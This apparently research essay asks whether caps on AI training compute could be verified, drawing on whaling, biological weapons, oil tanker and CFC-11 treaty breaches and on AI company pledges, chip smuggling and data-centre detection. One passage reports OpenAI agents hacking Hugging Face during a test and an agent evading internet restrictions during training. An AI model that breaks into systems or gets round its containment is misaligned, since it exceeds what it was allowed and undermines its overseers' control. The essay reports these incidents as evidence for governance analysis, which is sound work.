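Soviet ships killed about 177,000 more whales than they reported, which was half as many again as the reported catch. The totals understate the damage because much of the secret catch came from species that the International Whaling Commission was trying to protect. Two Soviet fleets killed about 25,000 Antarctic humpbacks in two seasons, and whaling stations in Australia and New Zealand had to close because so few humpbacks were left. The fleets also reported more fin whales than they had caught, and Ivashchenko and Clapham are not sure why.

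In the North Pacific, Soviet fleets reported totals closer to the true number of whales killed, but they falsely reported large numbers of small female sperm whales as males. The IWC concluded from these reports that whalers were taking too many males, so it lowered the minimum legal length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to encourage them to catch females instead. This relaxed the rule that had protected the small females, which were the whales in most danger.

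Governments also set the limits too high. They counted the main Antarctic catch in "blue whale units", based on how much oil each kind of whale yields, so that one blue whale equalled two fin whales, 2.5 humpbacks or six sei whales. In 1958 the limit was 15,000 units, 5,000 more than the IWC's scientists had suggested. Soviet cheating added less than that. In the 1962–63 season, the Soviet Union took 4,353 units, about 1,350 (45%) more than its agreed share of 3,000. Even including the hidden Soviet catch, all the fleets together took 12,844 units that season and stayed within the overall limit.

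Cheating mattered more as the limits fell. By 1968–69 the Soviet share of the limit was below 1,000 units and the actual catch was 2,674, an overrun of at least 167%. As with bluefin tuna, the percentage overrun rose while the catch fell.

The Soviet Union cheated to meet production targets, not to gain a decisive lead over anyone. Planners set a target for each fleet, and crews who met it earned a bonus of 25% to 60% of their salary. The next year's target was often based on what they had just achieved. Soviet inspectors sailed with the fleets and kept honest records. In 1966, they found that one fleet had killed 4,391 of its 6,006 whales (73%) in violation of the rules. Two years later, inspectors on the same fleet punished crews for killing undersized whales until the ministry told the inspectors to help meet the target. The government had much more accurate figures than it gave the IWC,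 so an outsider with access to its records could have exposed the fraud.

Other countries had clues that the Soviet Union was cheating. It increased its Antarctic fleets from two to four while promising to take a share that two could easily have caught. Its ships returned two tags that scientists had fired into humpbacks, but reported finding them in a sperm whale and a fin whale. Three scientists whom the IWC had asked to assess the stocks found the Soviet data so strange that they left most of it out. In 1960 Norwegian whaling companies and officials discussed the cheating among themselves, but nobody raised it at the IWC because they feared the Soviet Union would leave. The treaty also had no procedure for reporting another country's violations.

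The full story came out only after the Soviet Union collapsed. The introduction to *The Truth About Soviet Whaling*, a memoir by the Soviet whale scientist Berzin, describes the speech in which a Russian admitted the fraud to 1,500 scientists.

### What international observers changed

Norway proposed international observers in 1954, but they did not start work until 1972. Soviet delegates repeatedly found reasons to delay. They refused to discuss the plan while some whaling countries were outside the treaty, and later insisted on renegotiating how countries divided the catch. At one point they would accept observers only from communist countries. Japan, which was also falsifying some of its records, often helped delay the plan.

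A secret Soviet report from 1961 helps to explain the reluctance. It stated that 60% of the whales Soviet fleets killed in the Antarctic were taken against the rules, and that the fleets would have to stop these catches once observers arrived. People inside the industry evidently expected a few outside observers to end most of the cheating.

They were largely right. In 1971–72, the last season before the scheme began, three Soviet fleets took 2,134 units in the Antarctic and 11,221 sperm whales. The large-scale illegal catches stopped when the observers came aboard.

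Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell point out in *Soviet illegal whaling* (2011) that some cheating continued. According to Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought*, Soviet whalers illegally killed at least 17 blue whales in the scheme's first year. When a boat caught a forbidden whale, its crew radioed the factory ship, where the crew distracted the observer for the half hour they needed to cut up the whale. The observers on Soviet ships came from Japan, which was buying Soviet whale meat. Ivashchenko and Clapham write that some observers knew about illegal catches and went along with them.

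The observers probably caused much of the improvement, since the large illegal catches continued until the season before they arrived. But at about the same time, the IWC replaced the blue whale unit with a separate limit for each species, and fewer whales were left to catch. The Japanese observers also show why it matters who does the inspecting. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, which should work better as long as neither country gains from the other's breaches.

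### A weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspection body. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme. In the 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that did genuine medical work as a cover for developing weapons. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Russia has never published a complete account of what the programme made, so the size of the breach is still uncertain.

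In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Matthew Meselson and colleagues largely settled the matter in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) by mapping where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and farm animals had died further along the same line. The researchers could not investigate in the city until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

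The best evidence about the wider programme came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes and defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the programme had continued in breach of the treaty. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits stopped within a few years and never included Russia's military laboratories.

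It is unclear whether inspections would have prevented the breach, since a government willing to run a secret programme of this size would also have tried to deceive inspectors. But they might have removed one of its motives. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the United States was cheating too. In fact, President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the United States had destroyed its stockpile. People who want verification in place before agreeing to limits most fear this outcome, in which the Soviet Union built more weapons after the United States had given up its own.

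Governments spent much of the 1990s negotiating a system of inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss determined cheats while exposing commercial and military secrets. Tanks that grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. Inspectors of AI data centres would face a similar difficulty, because the chips used to serve customers can also train models.

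### Two rules for oil tankers

The tanker treaties mentioned earlier limited the amount of oil that ships could dump at sea and later also required certain equipment on board. After a delivery, about 0.4% of the cargo still clings to the inside of a tanker's tanks. Crews used to fill or rinse the tanks with seawater and pump the dirty water overboard, so a ship that had carried 100,000 tonnes of oil could discharge 400 tonnes in one voyage. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, reports that later rules limited a ship's discharge to 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity per voyage, or about seven tonnes in this example. Away from the coast, a ship could release no more than 60 litres per mile.

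A patrol could catch a captain breaking the 60-litre limit only by finding the tanker while it was discharging, and then only the country where the ship was registered could prosecute. The limit for the whole voyage was easier to check, because a tanker that arrived with clean tanks had almost certainly dumped too much. But inspectors had to check the tanks in the oil-exporting country where it came to load, far from the beaches it had polluted.

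New ships had to have separate ballast tanks, which kept ballast water from mixing with oil. Large tankers built after 1982 also had to be able to wash their tanks with crude oil instead of seawater. An inspector in any port could look for this equipment and detain a ship that lacked it.

*Regime design matters* (Mitchell 1994) reports that owners complied with the equipment rules far more than with the discharge limits. Both rules gave owners a strong financial reason to cheat. They applied to the same countries over the same period, so differences between countries or decades cannot explain the result.

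Based on cost alone, one would have expected the opposite result. Separate ballast tanks added about $5 million to the price of a ship and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, while careful handling could save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage. The industry preferred the discharge limits, but independent shipowners often carried other people's oil, so they had less reason to save it.

In a second article, Mitchell (1994) attributes the success to rules that prevented most violations. A captain could dump oil on every voyage, usually with nobody watching, whereas an owner decided about the tanks only once and needed a shipyard to build the illegal ship and ports to let it in. AI developers similarly depend on a few suppliers of advanced chips, and those suppliers could refuse to deliver to a data centre without the required monitoring equipment.

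An equipment rule takes time to work because it applies mainly to new ships, and its value depends on how well the equipment prevents violations. A tanker with the required tanks could still dump some oil, just as a data centre operator could still break a compute cap by finding a way to evade the required monitoring devices.

### CFC-11

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers used mainly to make insulating foam. It destroys ozone, so the Montreal Protocol required every country to stop producing it by 2010. Governments report their own production, and they had reported close to zero since 2006.

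Scientists can check these reports against measurements of CFC-11 in the air. Reactions high in the atmosphere destroy the gas slowly, with an average lifetime of about 57.5 years, so its concentration would fall by about 1.7% a year if nobody emitted any more. Old foam still leaks the gas, which makes the real decline slower, but the decline should have sped up as less gas remained in the foam.

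Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) found in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 fell by 0.85% a year from 2002 to 2012 but by only 0.4% a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. A simple model suggested that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes (±5,000), from about 54,000 to 67,000.

Montzka and colleagues tested other explanations for the apparent increase in CFC-11 emissions. Changes in atmospheric circulation could account for at most half of it. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had also grown by 50%, which pointed to a new source in the north. At an observatory in Hawaii, high readings of CFC-11 began to coincide with high readings of other industrial gases from eastern Asia. Leaks from old foam would have had to speed up implausibly to explain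 the increase, so they concluded that someone was probably making the gas again.

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced much of the rise to eastern China. They used wind data to work out the origin of plumes of polluted air that monitoring stations in eastern Asia had detected. At least 40% to 60% of the global increase came from eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, according to NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*.

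Reports by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning group, and the New York Times had also suggested that Chinese foam makers were using the banned gas, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*. HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?* reports that evidence against 18 companies emerged in 2018. China's environment ministry disputed the atmospheric findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties.

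Emissions then fell, as the estimates in NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) show.

| Period | Global emissions (tonnes a year) | Eastern China (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 | 7,200 |
| Peak of the breach, from 2014 | 70,000 | 15,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 | 5,000 |

Inside Climate News, in *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*, credits the studies and investigations with prompting a Chinese crackdown. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, write only that timely reporting and action in China may have helped. They found that emissions of related chemicals began to fall one to two years before those of CFC-11, so some illegal production may have stopped before Montzka and colleagues published their findings in May 2018.

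Even this check was slow and incomplete. Five years passed between the start of the rise and its publication. There are too few monitoring stations to identify the source of the remaining emissions. Air measurements also detect only the gas that has escaped, while the treaty limits production. NOAA estimates that the illegal production left between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of the gas in new foam and other products, which will leak it for years.

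### Breaches that nobody has found

The whaling, biological weapons and CFC-11 cases are well known partly because someone eventually proved a breach. Public proof took 46 years for Soviet whaling and 17 years for the Soviet biological weapons programme.

| Case | Breach began | Public proof | What provided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet whaling | 1948 | 1994 | Russian scientists, after the Soviet collapse |
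| Soviet biological weapons | 1975, when the ban took effect | 1992 | A defector, then Russia's admission |
| CFC-11 | about 2013 | 2018 | Measurements of the air |

In 1993, Chayes and Chayes cited whaling as a success for self-reporting. Historians might still do so if the Soviet Union, which secretly broke the whaling limits, had survived. Other secret breaches may be missing from the record because the governments responsible are still in power.

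Collecting famous cases can also make cheating look more common than it is. Suppose governments secretly break 20 of 100 treaties and outsiders discover ten of the breaches. Counting known violations would give a cheating rate of 10%, half the true figure. But if researchers write about all ten scandals and only five of the treaties that seem to have worked, two-thirds of their cases will involve cheating. The four cases here therefore cannot show how often states break unverified limits, but they are better evidence of how breaches stay hidden and what exposes them.

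The Montreal Protocol is less vulnerable to this problem because the atmosphere mixes emissions from every country, including undetected cheats. Montzka and colleagues estimate that global CFC-11 emissions fell 85%, from a peak of about 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s to 54,000 in the decade after 2002. At the height of the breach, they were still 81% below the peak. According to NOAA, the treaty has reduced the concentration of ozone-depleting chlorine in the atmosphere by about 15% since 1994. Rigby, in *An unexpected rise in global CFC-11 emissions*, calls the treaty extremely successful.

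So a limit that relied mainly on countries' own reports achieved most of its purpose despite a serious violation. But it had advantages a compute cap would lack. Manufacturers found substitutes for the banned gases, whereas a developer that wants the most powerful model in the world has no obvious substitute for training it. Richer countries also helped poorer ones pay for the change, and members restricted trade with countries that did not join.

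### How far the comparison with AI goes

Whaling most clearly repeats the pattern from fishing, in which governments set a generous limit and boats then exceed it. The limits on biological weapons and CFC-11 were zero, so governments had no number to inflate, and any production for a banned purpose was a breach. Governments could haggle over the number in a compute cap, as they did with whaling.

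Frontier AI needs far fewer sites than bluefin fishing needs boats, which should make checking easier, but having few sites to check did not prevent fraud in whaling. Only 21 fleets hunted in the Antarctic in 1961–62, and outsiders knew how many each country had. Soviet fraud continued because no independent observer was on board. Similarly, satellites may find a large data centre without revealing what its chips are doing. One of the better clues in whaling was that the Soviet Union had more ships than it needed to catch its quota. A government could look for a similar mismatch between a rival's chips and its declared work, but a data centre's operators could plausibly claim to be using almost any number of chips to serve customers.

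A single breach could also matter much more in AI. Each illegal whale brought a small gain, so the Soviet fleets had to cheat thousands of times, and other countries had decades to respond. One illegal training run might take only a few months, far less time than outsiders took to prove any of the breaches in the table above. Biological weapons are the nearest comparison, because both sides feared what a rival might gain in secret. But the Soviet programme did not give the Soviet Union a decisive lead, and a secret training run might not give one either. If it did not, the slow methods that eventually worked for CFC-11 would look much more useful.

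Those methods depended on a gas that lasts for decades and spreads around the world, so an observatory in Hawaii could detect emissions from Chinese factories. Underground nuclear tests also produce a detectable signal because they shake the ground. A training run uses electricity and gives off heat, but so does other work on the same chips, and the run's electricity use and heat stop when it ends. If a company released an illegally trained model, the model's capabilities might reveal the violation, but a government could avoid that risk by keeping the model for its own use.

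A tonne of CFC-11 does as much harm in the atmosphere now as it did in 1987, so a fixed ban stayed effective. A compute cap would become less effective unless governments kept lowering it as training methods improved. The IWC's record of updating its limits is discouraging. It began discussing a replacement for the blue whale unit in 1956 and did not finish replacing it until 1972, when few of the largest whales were left.

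## How AI companies and chip buyers have kept to unverified limits

Like fishing and whaling, AI has a record of how well people have kept to limits, though it is short. No scientific body set any of these limits, so we can't compare the limits adopted with expert advice or use the record to tell whether governments would weaken such advice on compute. AI companies also wrote many of the promises themselves and presumably chose ones they expected to keep. This should make compliance look better than it would be under a demanding cap, as Downs and colleagues argued about treaties.

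A company can break or change a promise openly, or breach it in secret. Outsiders can count the open cases with some confidence, but they know about secret breaches only when somebody exposes them.

### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI came closer than any other leading developer has to promising a compute quota. It committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to a new "Superalignment" team, which was to work out how to control AI more intelligent than people. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites about six anonymous sources who said that the team never received anything close to that share and that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

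One of the sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1–2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. A later New Yorker investigation, as summarised by Tech Brew, found that the team got about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. That is far below the first two readings but would have fit the third. Disbanding the team then made a large fourth-year allocation unlikely.

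In the summer of 2024, Altman described OpenAI's promise as at least 20% of computing for safety work across the whole company. That version is easier to meet because many kinds of work count as safety. The original four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still claim that time remains. Outsiders can't check either version without a breakdown of how the company uses its chips.

Outsiders' knowledge of the case came from insiders. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly when he resigned that it had been "struggling for compute". Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back shares from former employees who criticised it, although Altman said it had never done so and would change the terms. The case supports the earlier argument that staff may expose a breach even at some risk to themselves.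 But the team had only about 25 members, and the full story came out after it had collapsed, too late to get it more chips.

### Promises that Anthropic changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, matches the safeguards on a model to the danger it poses. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company could not provide adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

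Anyone could confirm this change by comparing the two versions of the policy. As far as outsiders know, Anthropic had not broken the pledge, but it removed the pledge's protection for when several companies are close together. A limit matters most then, because each company has the most to gain from a larger training run and the most to lose by stopping. Companies could drop a voluntary compute cap in the same way, without exceeding it.

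An earlier change was harder to notice. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time its models reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with the third level's protections. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, it had not published the detailed warning signs for ASL-4 that the promise required. Anthropic replied that it had revised the system in October 2024 and that its current policy set capability thresholds for ASL-4. The company's main list of policy changes did not mention that the promise had been dropped, but a marked-up document linked from the same page did.

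A critical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, describes a pledge Anthropic made in June 2026 to slow down only if every rival did the same. If companies can't check whether their rivals have slowed down, each can keep such a pledge without ever slowing down itself.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on matters such as testing models, securing them and reporting on their risks. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on each question, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

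The companies scored 53% on average, from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, averaged 74%, and the other ten averaged 41%. These six include most of the American companies that a compute cap would affect.

The score measures disclosure, so it does not show that companies broke 47% of their promises. A company gets zero if it keeps a promise but publishes nothing about it, and it can get full marks for publishing a good policy that it ignores. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence. They also had no scores from before the commitments, so they could not tell whether any company had changed its behaviour.

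Companies scored worst on protecting their model weights from theft. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none scored more than two out of three. The paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. The lower figure is more plausible, because the average would be under 21% even if the other five companies had all scored two. Wang and colleagues concede that some of these companies may have good security that they prefer not to describe.

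The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated images and audio, but companies that made neither got the points automatically. The eight that made either averaged 84%. A compute cap would be much easier to score than most of these commitments, because compute can be measured in FLOP, while "protecting children" has no agreed measure. But Wang and colleagues' method would still depend on each company publishing its own compute figure.

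### Pauses that outsiders cannot time

Companies have also shown restraint when they had some reason not to. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, during a test of their hacking ability. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra*.

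OpenAI announced a broader pause in September after an agent evaded internet restrictions during training, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. Within days, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for release in October.

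Outsiders could confirm part of this. METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI risks, investigated the Hugging Face attack and published their findings, so the reason for the August pause does not depend on OpenAI's word. They studied the agents' behaviour but did not check whether training had stopped. Customers could see that no new model arrived in October, but not whether OpenAI had stopped training or was training something else.

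Anthropic's delay is better documented but also hard to verify. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. UA.News reports that Anthropic wanted to improve security and alignment first and that no safety incident had caused the delay. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving models to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller experiments continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for some of the lost time.

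Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one. The best evidence that the delay was real, which the same post describes, is a filing Anthropic made on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pre-training a new model "for more than a month". False statements in such a filing can bring lawsuits and penalties, so it is more convincing than an essay, but it does not show when training would otherwise have begun.

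It is also unclear how much Anthropic lost by delaying. If compute for the largest runs doubles every six months, it grows by about 17% in six weeks. Anthropic kept releasing products during the delay, and its share price rose about 7% on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches acknowledges that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise does not show what investors thought of the delay.

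Holding back a finished model is easier to check than delaying a training run, because outsiders can test a model that already exists. Amodei has said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a several-month lead by doing so. METR evaluated an early version in March, so an independent organisation knew the model existed months before June.

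Anthropic also says that for 14 days after training a frontier model, it will not use that model for research on making future ones more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. The company has similar discretion over what it discloses, even in its long published reports. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

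### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In this one-page document they endorsed four layers of control for each company: internal monitoring of its models, a team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord sets no measurable limit on training compute or anything else.

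Trump called the AI safety pact "morally binding", but nothing in it is legally binding. A former official of CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments, explains the problem in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. When CFIUS makes an agreement with a company, the law requires the terms to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. CFIUS lawyers would strike out the pact's central phrase, "we believe each company should implement", because nobody can show that a company has broken a statement of belief. The official found the word "will" only in a promise to meet regularly and discuss standards.

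The signatories use slightly stronger wording in a later sentence, quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, where they write that the companies "are committed to doing this". But the document sets no deadlines or penalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also does not name a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and two companies could pass very different audits.

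On 3 December, after a meeting with the signatories, the White House announced the first deadlines. The signatories had agreed to form the internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and would "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by then. In January, journalists will be able to ask each company who its auditor is, which gives them more to check than before. They will not be able to tell whether the controls work unless the auditors publish their findings.

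### Reporting compute to the European Union

The EU's rules are binding, but they also begin with self-reporting by companies. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached, or will reach, the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later.

The AI Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models that carry systemic risk. No list appears to be public as of early December 2026, so outsiders cannot tell how many developers have notified the Commission or whether any have failed to do so. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several others signed the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety. Signing shows that a company intends to cooperate, but not which models it has reported.

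Outsiders might try to find missing notifications by estimating compute themselves. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025. Such estimates work well when a developer publishes the details. Meta stated that its Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, that comes to 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the total Meta gave. But the match only shows that Meta's figures are consistent with one another.

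The developers of most leading models publish neither the number of weights nor the amount of training data. If an outsider's estimate of 3×10²⁵ FLOP for such a model could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from 3×10²⁴, which requires no notification in Europe, to 3×10²⁶, which is above the thresholds in both Europe and California. Scientists noticed the illegal CFC-11 when global emissions rose by about a quarter, but nobody could detect a 25% overrun of a compute cap with estimates this rough.

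In December, McCandlish gave a figure for Claude that outsiders cannot confirm, so they have to rely on the company. If he is right, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below the size at which California's law treats a model as a frontier model. Nothing suggests that the figure is false, and Anthropic had reasons besides regulation to publish it, but a company that wanted to avoid a threshold would make the same kind of statement.

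### Smuggled chips

Chip smuggling is the clearest case in AI of people breaking a binding rule and hiding it. Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China, and for most of that time it has rarely granted one. Sellers and officials depend heavily on what buyers say about where the chips will go, so a smuggler can set up a company in a third country, declare it as the final user and send the chips on to China.

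Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024 (*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Center for a New American Security, 2025). Their median estimate was 140,000. The range is wide because they had to infer the total from scattered evidence, such as press reports and sellers' claims.

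The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of banned Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. If each chip cost $50,000 to $60,000 as part of a finished server, that is about 17,000 to 20,000 chips, or 67,000 to 80,000 a year at that rate. This is below the median estimate for 2024 but well within its range. The two estimates are roughly compatible, since the newspaper's figure is a minimum and covers newer, more powerful chips.

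Even the lowest estimate of smuggled chips is more than 30 times the number of H100s needed to reach the strictest proposed cap in a hundred days. If one developer had used 140,000 smuggled H100s together, it could have performed almost 5×10²⁶ FLOP in that time. But the chips went to many buyers and included older models, so no single developer is likely to have had nearly that much computing power.

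US prosecutors have brought several cases, which the Justice Department announced as follows.

| Announced | Where | Charges or admissions |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | California | Two people charged with sending H100s and other chips to China through intermediaries |
| November 2025 | Florida | Four people charged; about 400 older A100 chips reached China |
| December 2025 | Texas | A company and its owner pleaded guilty; exports or attempted exports of at least $160 million in H100s and H200s |
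| March 2026 | New York | Three people charged over $2.5 billion in server sales to a company in South-East Asia; at least $510 million in servers allegedly sent on to China in spring 2025 |

These cases confirm that large-scale smuggling happened, but they are a poor measure of how much. Prosecutors choose cases they can prove, and the value of a case depends partly on which network they happened to find. More prosecutions in 2026 might mean more smuggling or better policing. The charges also came months or years after the first shipments, when the chips were already in use.

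Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of anyone diverting its AI chips. Prosecutors in the New York case say that hundreds of millions of dollars' worth were on their way to China that same spring. Huang may not have known, since Nvidia had sold the chips to a server maker, which resold them. But a supplier's assurance is weak evidence when the supplier cannot see where its products end up and loses sales if it checks too carefully.

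The Chinese buyers of smuggled chips had never agreed to the export controls, which the United States imposed on China. The smuggling is therefore weak evidence of whether China would keep to a cap that it had negotiated and that also bound American companies. It is better evidence of whether governments could stop chips from leaving the supply chain, which Koopmanschap and Barten list as one of the three jobs in checking any compute limit.

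The New York case also shows how a simple inspection can fail. Prosecutors allege that the defendants filled a warehouse with dummy servers and moved serial-number labels onto them so that auditors would believe the real machines had never left. An auditor who only counted the servers and read their labels would have missed the substitution, which switching the machines on would have revealed.

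## Finding undeclared chips and training runs

Smuggled chips threaten a compute cap only if somebody can gather enough of them in a place that inspectors do not know about. The largest breach that could go unseen therefore depends on how big a data centre can be before outsiders notice it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to fail before the monitoring of known data centres or the tracking of new chips, because those two have fallbacks. If inspectors lose confidence in what a monitored data centre is computing, they can cut its power. If they lose track of new chips, governments can halt production at the few factories that make them. Both steps are drastic, but they work about as well under a low cap as under a high one. Inspectors have to find a hidden data centre before they can switch it off, and a lower cap means they have to look for smaller ones.

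### How long a hidden cluster would need

A hidden cluster can exceed a cap only if it runs long enough. The figures in the table come from the run-size formula, again assuming that each H100 performs 4×10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9½ months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
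| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9½ months |

A thousand chips would reach the lowest proposed cap in about a month, so anyone enforcing that cap would have to be able to find sites that small or smaller. Ten thousand chips would take about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, by which time the chips and the model would be long out of date.

Long runs also give searchers more time. If searchers had a 5% chance each month of discovering a site with 10,000 H100s, they would have a 5% chance of finding it during a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and a 99% chance during a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. The real difference would be smaller, since they might also find the site during the months or years it takes to build.

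A hidden site with ten thousand H100s can perform about 1.3×10²⁶ FLOP in a year, whatever the cap. That is about 126 times the largest legal run under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, but only an eighth of the largest under a cap of 10²⁷. A strict cap therefore makes a small hidden site more valuable to a cheat, and also forces searchers to look for it. Supporters of a low cap can reply that the site is no more dangerous in itself than it would be under a high cap, and that a high cap lets everyone else train much larger models openly.

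### What satellites and power records can find

The best public evidence on detection comes from Epoch AI, which catalogues large AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, staff usually learn of a site from news, company announcements or social media, then check satellite images for cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. In one case they knew only that Amazon had built data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched images of the county for newly cleared land and matched the buildings there to an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana.

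Epoch then estimates the site's power from the number and size of the fans on the cooling units, and the number of chips from the power. Where Epoch could compare its estimates with another figure, such as one based on a known number of chips, they were between 77% and 118% of that figure.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. By 3 December 2026, Epoch put its coverage at 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%. Neither figure measures how well a search for hidden sites would do. Epoch left out many sites it could have found, because it concentrated on large ones, mostly in the United States and mostly opened since 2024. But the data centres it was looking for were easier to find than hidden ones, because their owners had applied for permits and often issued press releases.

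The researcher Joshua Clymer tested how well his automated classifier could recognise data centres of different sizes in satellite images. It recognised every site in his sample above 10 megawatts (MW), enough for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to show that the classifier can't detect small data centres, because one that could find a quarter of them would still miss all four about 32% of the time.

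Detection is likely to get worse at about this size, though, because smaller sites need less distinctive cooling. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or very large chillers but only about 2,000 square metres of floor. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so the combination stands out. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 needs little more than ordinary air conditioning.

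Searchers also have to rule out buildings that are not data centres. If a classifier wrongly flagged one building in a hundred, a search of a million buildings would produce 10,000 false alarms, and the searchers would have to check each one by other means.

Electricity records could shorten that list, because a data centre draws nearly constant power while most commercial buildings do not. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten use Pilz and Heim's estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW. Most of these presumably do ordinary computing. For sites above 0.1 MW, or about 100 H100s, Pilz and Heim estimate 10,000 to 30,000. Searchers would also need the electricity company's help, which a rival government could block.

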